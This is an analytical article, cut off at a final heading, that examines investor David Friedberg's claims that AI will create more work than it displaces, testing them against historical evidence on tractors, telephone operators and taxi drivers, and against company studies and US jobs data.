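# David Friedberg on AI and jobs: displacement, new work and the transition

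## Who David Friedberg is and what he claims about AI and jobs

David Friedberg is an American entrepreneur and investor, one of the four hosts of the podcast All-In, and the chief executive of Ohalo, a crop-breeding company. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will create more work than it destroys. He has made this case on All-In and in long interviews on other shows, mostly between 2024 and 2026. Several heads of AI companies have at times forecast the opposite, at least for office workers.

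Friedberg joined Google in its early years and left to found the business that became The Climate Corporation, which used weather records and statistical models to price risk for farmers. Monsanto, the seed and chemicals company, bought it in 2013 for about $1.1 billion. Since March 2026 he has also advised President Trump as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Most of his career has involved farming, which is also the source of one of his main historical examples, the tractor.

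All-In is a talk show about business, technology and politics, hosted by Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and Friedberg. All four invest in technology companies, but they disagree about AI's effect on jobs.

Sacks's view is closest to Friedberg's. StationLM, a site that publishes podcast transcripts and summaries, describes Sacks as a former White House "AI czar" in *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*. In the May 2026 episode transcribed in StationLM's *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026), he argued that jobs remain because somebody still has to supervise the AI and check its work. His example was the show's producer, who uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prepare a daily briefing for the hosts. Sacks had seen the long instructions for the briefing and thought the average person could not have written them. The producer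 then explained that Claude had written them, which makes the example awkward. Somebody still has to run the process, but that supports a much weaker claim about how many people a company needs.

Calacanis worries more, especially about drivers and entry-level staff. By November 2025 he was arguing that AI was causing youth unemployment, according to the summary in StationLM's *Does OpenAI Need a Bailout?*. His remarks in May 2026 were more mixed. He said four or five hundred people had applied for six places on a training programme at his investment firm, and about 80% of them chose to build software instead of writing a memo. He concluded that new college graduates know how to use AI, while those who graduated five or ten years earlier feel lost.

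Palihapitiya prefers to ask whether people want the jobs they might lose, since nobody asks Amazon warehouse workers that. He also distrusts AI companies' recent optimism about employment, which he links to their plans to go public.

That suspicion of motive is reasonable, and it applies to Friedberg as well. He employs people and would benefit from tools that let each of them produce more. His investments do better if the public and the government let AI spread quickly. As a member of PCAST, he advises the administration that would have to regulate AI or pay to support the people who lose their jobs to it. These interests are a reason to want outside evidence whenever he offers his own experience of running companies as proof, though they don't make him wrong.

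### Four claims

Friedberg usually presents his view as a single optimistic story, but it contains at least four claims, and some could be true while others are false.

**Past technology never reduced total employment.** This claim concerns the total number of jobs, so it is compatible with a great deal of displacement, meaning the loss of a worker's job or tasks to a machine or program, whether or not other jobs appear. The claim would still be true if a million people lost their work in one trade while more than a million found work in others. It also doesn't address the length of the transition, the period in which displaced workers have not yet found comparable work.

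Friedberg has not been consistent about how much displacement he expects. In April 2026 he told Chris Williamson, host of the podcast Modern Wisdom, that there was "a risk of too much change too fast", which could break the social order (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He thought the West was probably in that phase already. Two months later he said on All-In, "There is no job loss with AI". Taken literally, the June remark denies any displacement. His historical claim doesn't require anything that strong, so it would be unfair to treat the two as the same.

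**Friedberg argues that new kinds of work appear that nobody can name in advance.** New work here means occupations and specialities that did not exist until a technology or a rise in incomes created demand for them. On Modern Wisdom, he gave his standard example of the car, which created trades that people worried about the horse business had not imagined.

He then described one form the new work might take. He said people assume that corporations will own the robots, and asked why everyone couldn't have one. In his example, someone with a robot in the garage could tell it to start a custom bicycle shop. The robot would order the parts and machinery, build the bicycles and ship them, and the owner would sell them online without knowing how to make one.

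This picture depends on what Friedberg calls diffusion, in which a few firms profit from a new technology at first, then it becomes cheap and everybody benefits. He recalled that people once expected Cisco, which made the switches that carry internet traffic, to control everything. Later, ordinary people opened shops on Etsy and Shopify. He expects AI to go the same way, because anyone can already download a free model and run it at home. Consistent with this, Palihapitiya has said that freely available models, combined with his own company's software, cost 16.4 times less than Claude, according to StationLM's summary of a July 2026 episode.

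Even if he is right about diffusion, someone who owns a robot may not make a living from it. If every garage can turn out custom bicycles, their price will fall, and most of the gain will go to buyers. That may be very good for living standards, but it doesn't replace a lost wage.

Williamson raised a different objection, that some people would not be able to start their own businesses. When horses left Manhattan, a stable worker could take a job at a business somebody else had started, but under Friedberg's account he would have to start one himself. Friedberg doubted that this would exclude people. He holds that everyone has innate agency, meaning the capacity to decide for themselves what to do next, and that schools, employers and governments have suppressed it by telling people at each step what they will get. He cited people who earn money on TikTok, Instagram, Shopify and Etsy, including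 sellers of custom cat blankets who, he said, make $300,000 a year.

Those examples show that some people respond to a new opening in ways nobody predicted, but not how many can. Friedberg said "X number of millions of Americans" earn tens of thousands of dollars a year this way, without giving a figure for X. The people who come to mind are also the ones who succeeded. Judging a displaced accountant's odds would require knowing what the median shop earns and how many people opened one and gave up.

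Friedberg claims that companies use AI mainly to raise revenue by making and selling more, rather than to cut costs by spending less on staff. Both uses start from a rise in productivity, which is output per hour of human work.

What happens next depends on how much more of a product people buy when it becomes cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of demand. Suppose ten people make 100 units a week, and a new tool lets five people do it. The company cuts its price. If sales rise to 300 units, it now needs fifteen people, but if they rise only to 120, it needs six. In the simplest case, where the price falls in proportion to the labour each unit takes, employment grows only if sales grow by a larger factor than productivity did. So this third claim can't rest on what managers intend, because a chief executive may want to expand and still find that customers have enough of the product.

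**Friedberg claims that government income support is the wrong answer to job losses from AI.** He mainly has in mind universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, with no test of need and no duty to work. The older remedy, retraining, teaches displaced workers the skills for another occupation and is paid for by the state, an employer or the workers themselves.

In the Modern Wisdom interview, Friedberg explained some of his dislike of government remedies. Since Franklin Roosevelt's time, he said, Western governments have made promises they can no longer keep, such as a home for everyone and a good job for anyone with a degree. People who have relied on those promises have more to lose from change, and so fear it more. He also expects attempts to hold AI back to fail, because a state can control a scarce material like uranium, but software can be copied and run anywhere.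 He mentioned a New York measure against AI tools that give legal or medical advice, and asked what would stop him from running a model on his own computer.

That second argument is fairly persuasive against bans, but it has no bearing on income support, since a government that can't stop people from running a program can still send them money. Someone could accept Friedberg's first three claims and still want generous payments during the transition. The case against UBI has to rest on what the payments cost and how they affect recipients.

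### When he said what

- **July 2024:** Friedberg argues against universal basic income on All-In.
- **May 2025:** He replies on the show to forecasts that AI will soon eliminate a large share of white-collar jobs.
- **March 2026:** He takes up the question of whether there is a limit to how much people will consume, on which the demand for new work depends.
- **13 April 2026:** Modern Wisdom releases the interview in which he describes robots for everyone and the risk of overly fast change.
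- **Mid-June 2026:** He states the view in its bluntest form, "There is no job loss with AI".
- **31 August 2026:** He returns to the subject in a long interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO.

It is unclear whether Friedberg has changed his view since August. In November 2026 the hosts spent hours discussing the midterm elections, in which the Republicans lost heavily, and why voters were so angry. Koebler's *Silicon Valley Podcast Hosts Try to Understand Why Regular People Are Mad* (2026) is a scathing account of the post-election episode. Palihapitiya wanted wage earners to feel that they own more of the American economy, and Sacks insisted that the economy was "quite good" whatever people believed. Koebler countered with survey data showing that more than half of Americans can't afford to build an emergency fund. Palihapitiya's and Sacks's remarks are loosely related to work, but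 they aren't evidence of Friedberg's views.

### How far to trust the transcripts

Friedberg made almost all of these claims in speech, so the recordings are the primary source. Most transcripts in circulation are machine-generated and often don't name the speakers. Anyone quoting Friedberg should check the audio to confirm that he is the speaker, and give the episode's title and date so that others can check too.

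Remarks from the episode of 29 May 2026 are easy to misattribute. Friedberg was absent, although the show notes from All-In (2026) advertise a "Great AI Jobs Debate" and the programme's title includes his name, as it does every week. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist who made his career at Benchmark, sat in for him while Friedberg was busy with potato seed at Ohalo. StationLM labels the voices only as Speakers A to D, so a reader has to work out from the banter, such as a complaint about a guest in his pool house, that Speaker C is Palihapitiya.

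Speaker D in that jobs debate is Gurley, and Friedberg said nothing in it. Gurley argued that people with high agency would thrive, and that a worker who is ambivalent about the job could be "a sitting duck". His remarks could easily be mistaken for Friedberg's, because Friedberg had made agency the centre of his own argument six weeks earlier.

The software also gets facts wrong. The summary attached to the same transcript attributes a papal letter on AI to Pope Francis, when the hosts were discussing Pope Leo XIV. The software also writes Gurley's website, rdad.org, as "our dad.org". The summaries of episodes 285 to 287, from August 2026, on the show's own site all list the effect of AI on jobs among the topics but don't identify which host took which side.

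Even a transcript that names the speakers can attribute words to the wrong person. Near the end of the exchange about agency, Williamson wondered whether reliance on AI might weaken the capacity Friedberg was counting on. In The Singju Post's version, the next words are "You're right", followed by an admission that this is one of the concerns, and they appear under Williamson's name. The passage reads very much as if two speakers' words were merged. If the words are Friedberg's, he conceded an important point, but only the recording can settle who said them.

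His figures need checking too, since he gives them in conversation. He told Williamson that income per head in China rose from $3,000 to $30,000 "in just a couple of years". The World Bank puts the 2024 figure at roughly $13,000 at market exchange rates, and the rise from $3,000 took more than fifteen years.

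## The argument from history: tractors, mainframes and new occupations

Friedberg thinks people have always dreaded the next big change, and that their fears have usually turned out wrong. On Modern Wisdom he gave the example of fertiliser. In the late nineteenth century Europe relied on guano, bird droppings shipped from islands off South America, and people feared famine as the deposits shrank. Then chemists learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, and the population soared. In The Singju Post's transcript he groups AI with climate change and COVID as scares of the same kind.

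The story is roughly right, but the alarm helped prevent the disaster. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat and called on other chemists to solve the nitrogen problem, which they did. When people avert a disaster by taking a warning seriously, their success is a poor reason to ignore the next warning.

His examples about jobs are closer to the point, and the tractor is the most important of them.

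### The tractor

Friedberg used the tractor as an example on All-In in July 2024, and he cited the fall in farming's share of all work on The Diary of a CEO in August 2026. He made the argument more fully in May 2025, in the All-In episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*. He said that 60% of Americans worked in agriculture before the industrial revolution, and that people who had tilled fields by hand moved to better jobs indoors when tractors and factories came. By his account, the working week fell from a hundred hours to forty-five or fifty. He expects AI to bring it below thirty, with higher pay.

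Sixty percent is about right for farming's share of the labour force in 1850, when there were no tractors. By 1900, still before tractors were common, the share was about 40%. The table shows the economic historian Stanley Lebergott's estimates of the farm and total labour force, from *Manpower in Economic Growth* (1964), alongside the government's count of tractors.

| Year | Farm workers | Whole labour force | Farm share | Tractors on farms |
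|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 11.7 million | 29.1 million | 40% | almost none |
| 1920 | 10.8 million | 41.6 million | 26% | 0.2 million |
| 1940 | 9.6 million | 56.3 million | 17% | 1.6 million |
| 1960 | 6.0 million | 74.1 million | 8% | 4.7 million |

Between 1900 and 1920, farming's share of employment fell by fourteen percentage points, mainly because the rest of the economy added more than thirteen million workers. The number of farm workers fell by less than a million. Most farm job losses came after 1940, once tractors were widespread and factories were hiring.

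So a falling share can mean that machines displaced workers or that employment grew elsewhere, and with the tractor both happened. Over the sixty years, farming lost under six million workers while everything else gained about fifty million. Former farm workers can account for only a small part of that gain. Most of it came from population growth, immigration and women taking paid work. Cheaper food probably helped by leaving families more to spend on other things, but crediting the tractor with fifty million jobs would overstate its effect.

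The move Friedberg describes, from farm work to other jobs, also depended on whether other employers were hiring at the time. In the early 1930s, when factories were laying people off, the American farm population rose because people had nowhere better to go.

His figures for hours are also inaccurate. American factory workers worked about sixty hours a week in 1890, and a hundred was never normal. Unions and the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 helped bring about the forty-hour week, as did machines, so the thirty-hour week may require more than technology.

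### Mainframes, magazines and taxis

Friedberg's second example is the fear in the 1960s that mainframes, which were room-sized computers, would put office workers out of a job. Such fears led President Johnson to appoint a national commission on automation, which concluded in 1966 that technology eliminates jobs, not work. That is roughly Friedberg's position, though the commission also recommended a floor under family incomes, which is not part of his position. Unemployment fell from nearly 6% in 1963 to 3.5% in 1969, but a large tax cut and the Vietnam War pushed up demand in those years, so the episode can't show that computers would have been harmless in a slump.

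Friedberg makes the same argument with desktop computers, Photoshop and the magazine business. Publishing supports him to a degree, because desktop software created a new occupation, the desktop publisher, who laid out pages on a screen. But it also shows that new work can be short-lived. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 32,000 desktop publishers in 2006. By the early 2020s there were around 5,000, because better software had let writers and designers do the layout themselves.

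The taxi example is weaker. Friedberg cites New York cab drivers who moved to Uber, and in May 2025 he said that people came to Uber from other jobs because it paid more and gave them more control over their time. Many did choose it for the flexibility, but the record on pay is worse. Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), in *Drivers of disruption?*, compared American cities before and after Uber arrived. Taxi employment didn't fall, but the hourly earnings of drivers on wages dropped by about 10% relative to cities without Uber. In New York, Parrott and Reich (2018) used the city's trip records to estimate that app drivers earned a median of $14.25 an hour after expenses. The city then imposed a minimum pay rate.

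Cab drivers who owned a medallion, the city permit needed to run a yellow cab, did much worse. Medallions sold for more than a million dollars in 2014 and for under $200,000 a few years later. Many owners were immigrant drivers who had borrowed nearly the whole price. Brian Rosenthal's 2019 investigation for The New York Times found that more than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy. He put much of the blame on reckless lending that began well before Uber, so it would be unfair to blame the app for all of it. But owners who switched to driving for Uber still had to repay their loans. In 2021, after a hunger strike by drivers, the city agreed to back a plan that capped the debts at $170,000.

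Total employment doesn't measure any of this. A man who goes from driving his own cab to driving for Uber with half a million dollars of debt counts as one job both before and after.

### Occupations nobody had thought of

Friedberg's claim about new work is the part of his history that holds up best. His car example includes mechanics, petrol stations, motels, roadside coffee houses and new towns along the highways. His modern list includes yoga instructors, dog walkers, podcasters and influencers. Few people in 1940 would have predicted that any of these would become a common way to earn a living. Only some of them depend on a new technology; dog walkers, for example, exist because enough households can afford to pay one.

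Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller (2024), in *New Frontiers*, estimated that about 60% of people at work in 2018 were in kinds of job that the US Census Bureau's index of job titles did not list in 1940. The bureau uses the index to classify the jobs people write on their forms, and adds new titles as they turn up. The economists compared successive editions from 1940 to 2018 to find the additions, which include artificial intelligence specialist and sommelier.

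The figure supports Friedberg's argument, but it doesn't mean that technology created 60% of today's jobs, because some new titles describe narrower versions of old jobs. It also leaves out the old jobs that disappeared over the same period, so it doesn't show the net effect on employment.

To find out where the new titles appear, the same economists matched the text of patents to job descriptions and separated inventions that do a worker's tasks from inventions that make the worker's output more useful. New titles appear mostly in occupations exposed to the second kind. Employment shrank in occupations exposed to the first kind, and that effect has grown stronger since about 1980, while the gains from the second kind have not. Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser degree, in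 low-paid services. A displaced clerk could move into a new clerical job more easily than into a new job in cybersecurity.

Friedberg forecasts growth in media, entrepreneurship and in-person services over the coming decades. One of his examples is a $40 latte made by a person, which seems at odds with his May 2025 prediction that automation could cut the price of an $8 latte to $2. Labour is around a third of a typical café's sales, so eliminating its cost entirely would bring the $8 latte down to a little over $5. Reaching $2 would also require lower spending on rent, milk and equipment.

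The two prices can coexist if most people buy the machine's coffee and a few pay twenty times as much for the company of a barista. Hand-made furniture has survived alongside factory furniture in a similar way, but that trade is small. A great many customers would have to buy $40 lattes for them to provide work for much of the labour force.

### What happened to the people displaced

Friedberg's historical argument is about total employment. Researchers who have followed individual workers have found less encouraging results, most clearly in the case of the telephone.

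In the 1920s, connecting calls by hand at a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T installed automatic switching in more than half of its network, one city at a time. This let *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compare cities that had just automated with cities that hadn't yet. The number of young women working as operators fell by more than half after a city automated.

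Young women who came of working age after the change were about as likely to have a job as before, because they found work as secretaries and in restaurants. This is good evidence for Friedberg's view of total employment, and better than his own examples because it includes a comparison group.

The new jobs went to younger women, and the operators themselves fared worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced the operators from one census to the next, using family trees to follow women who changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators in the cities that had switched were more likely than those elsewhere to be in a lower-paid occupation or out of work.

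Something similar happens after ordinary mass layoffs. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their firms shrank in the 1980s. Around six years later, they still earned about 25% less than comparable workers who had kept their jobs. Machines were only one of the reasons those firms shrank, so this is evidence about losing a long-held job in general.

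The early industrial revolution is the hardest case for Friedberg's argument. On the same May 2025 episode, Sacks repeated an argument he credited to Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, that if AI displaced 10 to 20% of office workers, the economy would have to be growing by about 10% a year. Friedberg agreed and said, "That's more income for everyone." British history suggests that wages could take decades to catch up with growth. In *Engels' pause*, Robert Allen (2009) estimated from surviving records that output per worker rose by 46% from 1780 to 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%, with much of the difference going to profits. After 1840 wages caught up and then grew faster than output.

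Allen's figures are averages for a country that was also fighting Napoleon and growing very fast, so machines don't explain the whole gap. Britain had more people in work in 1840 than in 1780, which is all Friedberg's claim about totals requires. But sixty years is longer than a working life. *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*, a conversation on the economist Paul Krugman's site, recounts the usual history of the Luddites, the predictions of mass unemployment and then, "after a while", an adjustment. A handloom weaver born in 1790 was too old to work by the time that adjustment came.

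Friedberg also argues that falling prices will cushion the change. If everything costs half as much, he said, someone who works sixty hours a week can work thirty and live just as well. That's true for a person who keeps the job and the hourly wage, but lower prices do much less for a driver with no fares, who still has to buy groceries without any income from driving.

Friedberg deserves credit for naming the weakest premise in his own case, that workers will choose to move to better jobs. He is looking in the right area, but being unable to move is a different problem from not wanting to. Telephone operators had no say in whether an office would hire a thirty-five-year-old beginner over a girl of eighteen. Medallion owners could switch to Uber, but they would still have their debts. If the premise were that displaced workers will be *able* to move to better jobs, the research above would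 count against it fairly directly, at least for the generation that goes through the change.

### Whether this time is different

All of this concerns the transition. A deeper objection is that the history may not apply at all.

Calacanis raised one version in May 2025, when he asked Friedberg whether most driving jobs would be gone in five to ten years. Friedberg said that might be the wrong way to look at it and talked about investment. Calacanis asked again, this time about speed, and Friedberg answered, "The velocity is greater, but the benefit will be faster." He promised to come back to specific jobs, and when he did, he explained why people had become Uber drivers but never said what they would do next.

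Speed matters because the earlier changes were slow. Tractors took about forty years to spread across American farms, so many families could adjust by having their children take up other work. Friedberg's own account of restaurant robots suggests a much faster change. He said a kitchen system that once took a start-up years of custom programming can now learn its task and be running within weeks.

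The blog post *Is This Time Different?*, by a listener who signs himself Evis, replies to the case the All-In hosts made in October 2025. Evis argues that a buggy driver could become a taxi driver because cars still needed drivers, but an Uber driver can't become a Waymo driver because Waymo's cars drive themselves. He also expects the unforeseeable new industries to arrive, but to be heavily automated from the start.

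Tractors also displaced working animals. American farms kept about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that the use of human labour might decline in the same way. The comparison is limited, since horses can't retrain, vote or own shares. But it shows that cheaper production doesn't guarantee a use for everything that once did the work.

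Steven Bartlett, who hosts The Diary of a CEO, raised the general form of the objection with Friedberg in August 2026. He said that past machines took over physical work and people moved to work that needed thinking. He asked what third kind of work would be left if AI took over the thinking and robots took over the physical work.

Friedberg replied that people adapt and that nobody can name the new work in advance, though he conceded that the objection might hold on a long enough view. His reply has some force. Anyone in 1900 who demanded a list of future occupations would have got a bad one, but would have been wrong to conclude that there would be none. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs pocalypse*, the labour economist Edwards makes a related point, that technology changes the nature of work in ways that are very hard to see in real time. But "you can't foresee it"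 fits every possible future equally well, including one in which the new work never comes. The argument therefore depends on the record of past cases, and Bartlett asks whether those cases resemble this one.

Friedberg's own forecasts make it harder for him to argue from history. His robot in the garage "can do anything" and works 24 hours a day. If everyone can have such a machine, then Bartlett is right about physical work, and the owner of the bicycle shop has nothing left to do but have the idea. On Modern Wisdom, Williamson showed Friedberg "arm farms" in southern India, where young engineers strap cameras to their heads and fold laundry so that robots can learn from the footage. This fits Friedberg's theory that new work appears which nobody predicted, but he called it "obviously transitory".

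Economists have tried to work out exactly when the objection would hold. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with the economist Anton Korinek distinguishes the automation of thinking alone from full physical automation, and discusses when people remain complements to machines, meaning that better machines make their work worth more. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this by treating work as a set of tasks ranked by complexity, with machines moving steadily up the ranking. In the model, wages can keep rising forever if there is always a more complex task that people can do and machines can't yet, provided automation isn't too fast. If human ability has a ceiling and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation outpaces investment and leaves too many people competing for the remaining tasks.

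I think that is the central question, and we can't settle it from history because no earlier machine came close to matching the full range of human abilities. It would help to know how fast machines are approaching that point.

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct measure for work done on a computer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. The typical project had taken about eleven hours. AI agents got the same brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and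 about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A client would still reject more than half of the best model's work. The index also excludes physical work and projects that depend on talking with the client, which is a large part of many freelancers' jobs. Even so, the score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. The projects also closely resemble the media work and one-person businesses where Friedberg expects displaced people to go, so his "long enough view" may be a shorter period than he meant.

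Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives a reason not to read too much into such scores. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he takes seriously the prospect of AI that improves itself. He also expects future jobs to be radically different and to require a lot of adaptation. He agrees with Friedberg about sudden mass unemployment but is much less inclined to treat the adaptation as the easy part.

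In-person services are Friedberg's best answer to Bartlett. Some customers would choose a person over a machine that did the job better, just as audiences still pay to watch human chess players whom any phone could beat. Childcare, elder care, teaching, live performance and the $40 latte could all belong in this category. This work is probably safe for longer than an animator's, but its customers need incomes to pay for it. If most of the gains from AI go to the people who own the machines, workers such as baristas will depend on those owners buying a lot of in-person services.

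## The argument from companies and labour statistics

Friedberg also argues from what companies are doing with AI now. On All-In in June 2026, he argued that a company saves relatively little by using AI to cut staff. If it keeps its staff, one engineer can do many times as much work as before, which makes each new hire worth more to the company. The company therefore starts more products and hires more people to build them. His example was Ohalo, where there was a request for 15 more engineers.

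The first step of the argument is correct, since a company can't save more on labour than its wage bill, while its sales have no fixed limit. The rest of the argument depends on whether sales grow.

Friedberg made an earlier version of this argument, based on capital, on All-In in May 2025. He said a software engineer with AI tools can write perhaps twenty to fifty times as much software, so the money spent on that engineer's salary earns a much higher return. He argued that investors who can make twenty times their money instead of twice will invest far more, and that the extra capital will create jobs. He expected start-ups to receive more venture capital, while others were predicting one-person companies that wouldn't need any.

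This reasoning has a gap, because a company gets the twentyfold return when it has the tool and its rivals don't. Once they all have it, they compete on price and customers get much of the gain. A company also decides whether to hire based on what the next engineer would add, and the fifteenth usually works on a less promising idea than the first. And it can spend extra capital on computing instead of wages.

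Calacanis, who agreed with Friedberg, said in the same discussion that start-ups used to aim for $250,000 of revenue per employee, then $500,000, and now regularly reach $1 million. He took this as a sign of abundance. But a company with $1 million of revenue per employee needs only a quarter of the staff of one with $250,000 per employee to make the same sales, so it has to sell four times as much to employ as many people.

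### The painter with five robots

In Friedberg's example, a house painter who runs five robots keeps his job and gets far more done, but what happens to the other painters in town?

Suppose there are 100 house painters, each painting 2 houses a month, or 200 in all. With robots, each can paint 10. All 100 keep their jobs only if sales rise to 1,000 houses a month. If cheaper painting doubles sales to 400, 40 painters can do the work and 60 have to find other work. For sales to rise fivefold without new houses or new customers, an owner who used to repaint every ten years would have to repaint every two.

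Price cuts may not raise sales that much. Suppose wages make up 80% of the price of a paint job, the robots cost nothing, and paint and other expenses stay the same. If the labour in each job falls by four fifths, the price can fall to 36% of what it was. Sales have to rise fivefold to keep everyone at work, which takes an elasticity of demand of about 1.6, meaning that each 1% off the price raises sales by roughly 1.6%. Any money spent on the robots limits the price cut, so the elasticity has to be higher.

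Software may well pass this test, because companies want many programs they can't afford, but house painting probably doesn't. Friedberg's conclusion is therefore more plausible for the engineers he employs than for most of the trades he applies it to.

He replies that a family that pays less for painting spends or invests the difference, which creates work elsewhere. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the 60 lost jobs are a loss to the whole economy. But how much work it creates depends on where the money goes, since a restaurant meal pays for much more labour than a subscription to an AI service. The 60 painters also have to be able to do the new work, which may be in another town.

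The reply also depends on people always wanting more of something, which Friedberg himself has wondered about. According to Summify's *David Friedberg* (2026), a machine-written summary of a three-minute All-In clip from 2 March, he asked whether there might be a limit to what people can consume. If output grew beyond that limit, the usual links between productivity, prices and wages could break down. He also suggested that knowledge work might be a passing phase between the invention of general-purpose computers and the full arrival of AI. The wording is the summary's, but the worry is hard to reconcile with his confidence three months later.

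He may have been too pessimistic in March. Rich households spend several times as much as average ones and still find things to buy, so total consumption seems far from any limit. Demand for a single product reaches its limit much sooner, and that limit determines whether a particular painter or accountant keeps a job.

### Growing firms and shrinking firms

The best company evidence for Friedberg's view comes from a study by Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, and Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data. The study combined AI spending and payroll data for more than 21,000 American firms. Sacks described the results in an episode released on 3 July and transcribed in StationLM's *AI Sovereignty Wars, Palantir-Nvidia Deal, SCOTUS Birthright Ruling, Newsom's CA Budget Lie* (2026). Firms that spent the most on AI increased their headcount by about 10% in the two years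 after adopting it, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Their headcount grew in engineering, sales, administration and customer service. Headcount stayed flat at firms that spent little or nothing on AI.

Sacks said on air that this was a correlation and didn't prove that AI caused the hiring. Growing firms have more money and more reason to buy new software, and they would probably have hired more people anyway. A firm can also grow by taking customers from a competitor that then shrinks. Still, the study is evidence against the simplest fear, that companies will promptly get rid of staff after buying AI. Palihapitiya added that he hadn't seen layoffs at any customer of his software company.

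Friedberg went much further in that episode. He called the story of AI job loss "an absolute scam", then said AI would create "far more jobs than it is destroying", implicitly conceding that it destroys some. When Calacanis named customer support as a job that would go quickly, Friedberg told him to point to a support department that had shut down. Calacanis then turned to taxis and said Uber has stopped recruiting drivers in cities where Waymo has more than a couple of hundred cars. Friedberg objected, fairly, that Calacanis kept making predictions about the future, though his own claim about "far more jobs" was also a prediction.

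Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the obvious counterexample. As discussed in Friedberg's August 2026 interview with Bartlett, its staff had fallen from about 6,000 to under 3,000 while its revenue doubled. Revenue per employee had therefore roughly quadrupled, so, as in the painter example, sales would have had to quadruple for Klarna to keep everyone.

Friedberg's general answer, that savings get spent or invested elsewhere, also applies to Klarna, whose shareholders and customers have the money that used to pay three thousand salaries. That may support his claim about total employment, but Klarna expanded and also halved its staff, which doesn't fit his claim that companies mainly use AI to expand.

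Sacks had given a different answer in July. He said Klarna had promised to replace its customer service staff with AI, then reversed the decision a year later because customers wanted to be able to reach a person. Friedberg concluded that a "human in the loop", someone who supervises the AI or takes over from it, would become more valuable. Klarna did resume recruiting people for customer service, but its total headcount kept falling, mostly because it didn't replace people who left.

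Ohalo's request for engineers suggests that AI can make an extra engineer worth having at a young company with plenty left to build. It doesn't show how common such companies are, or whether Ohalo's rivals are cutting staff. Nor does it prove that fifteen engineers were hired, and it comes from an employer with an interest in the argument. Klarna is also only an example of what can happen, and for much the same reasons it doesn't show that most companies will shrink. Layoff announcements are poor evidence too. Edwards, the labour economist, told Platformer that a company may cut jobs because it hired too many people in the pandemic and is nervous about the economy, then credit AI because shareholders like to hear it.

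### The official figures

In June the show cited the official jobs report for May 2026. The latest report, for November, is harder to read as good news. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but mainly because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought slightly less than it had a year earlier.

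Economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one and employers are running out of people to hire.

Little of this has an obvious connection to AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, but a chatbot could do very few of them. If anything, it was a bad month for the in-person services where Friedberg expects growth. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, which Rainey attributes partly to massive investment in AI. This supports Friedberg's prediction that AI would attract capital, though factory jobs that depend on a building boom may disappear when the boom ends.

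Monthly job totals are also too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one economists have estimated. In spring 2026, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI eliminated about 25,000 American jobs a month and added about 9,000 by making workers more productive, for a net loss of about 16,000. According to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), the November release cut the government's figure for September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000. That revision is more than three times the monthly net loss Goldman estimated.

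If Goldman's figure of 16,000 jobs a month is right, Friedberg is wrong about the net effect so far, but not by much. That is about 190,000 jobs a year in a labour force of roughly 170 million.

Comparing occupations is more informative than looking at totals. Casey Newton, who interviewed Edwards for Platformer, cited government figures from May 2026 showing that employment had fallen by 0.2% in 18 occupations exposed to AI and risen by 0.8% in all others. Edwards called this "illustrative, but not definitive", because many exposed jobs are in technology companies that depend on investors and hire less when borrowing is expensive. She believes AI is already causing both job losses and job growth, and doubts that anyone will ever measure the balance well.

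The clearest answer to Friedberg's challenge to Calacanis comes from call centres. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), Revelio Labs found that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, about half the workers who leave call centres find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

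A 5.3% decline is much smaller than the disappearance Calacanis predicted, and the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. The Philippine industry association reported about 60,000 new jobs in call centres and similar businesses in 2025. But Revelio also supplied the workforce data for the study Sacks had quoted, so it would be odd to accept one result and dismiss the other. Sacks had anticipated part of this in July, when he said that American companies had moved their simplest support work abroad long ago and that the risk from AI was greatest there.

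### Young workers

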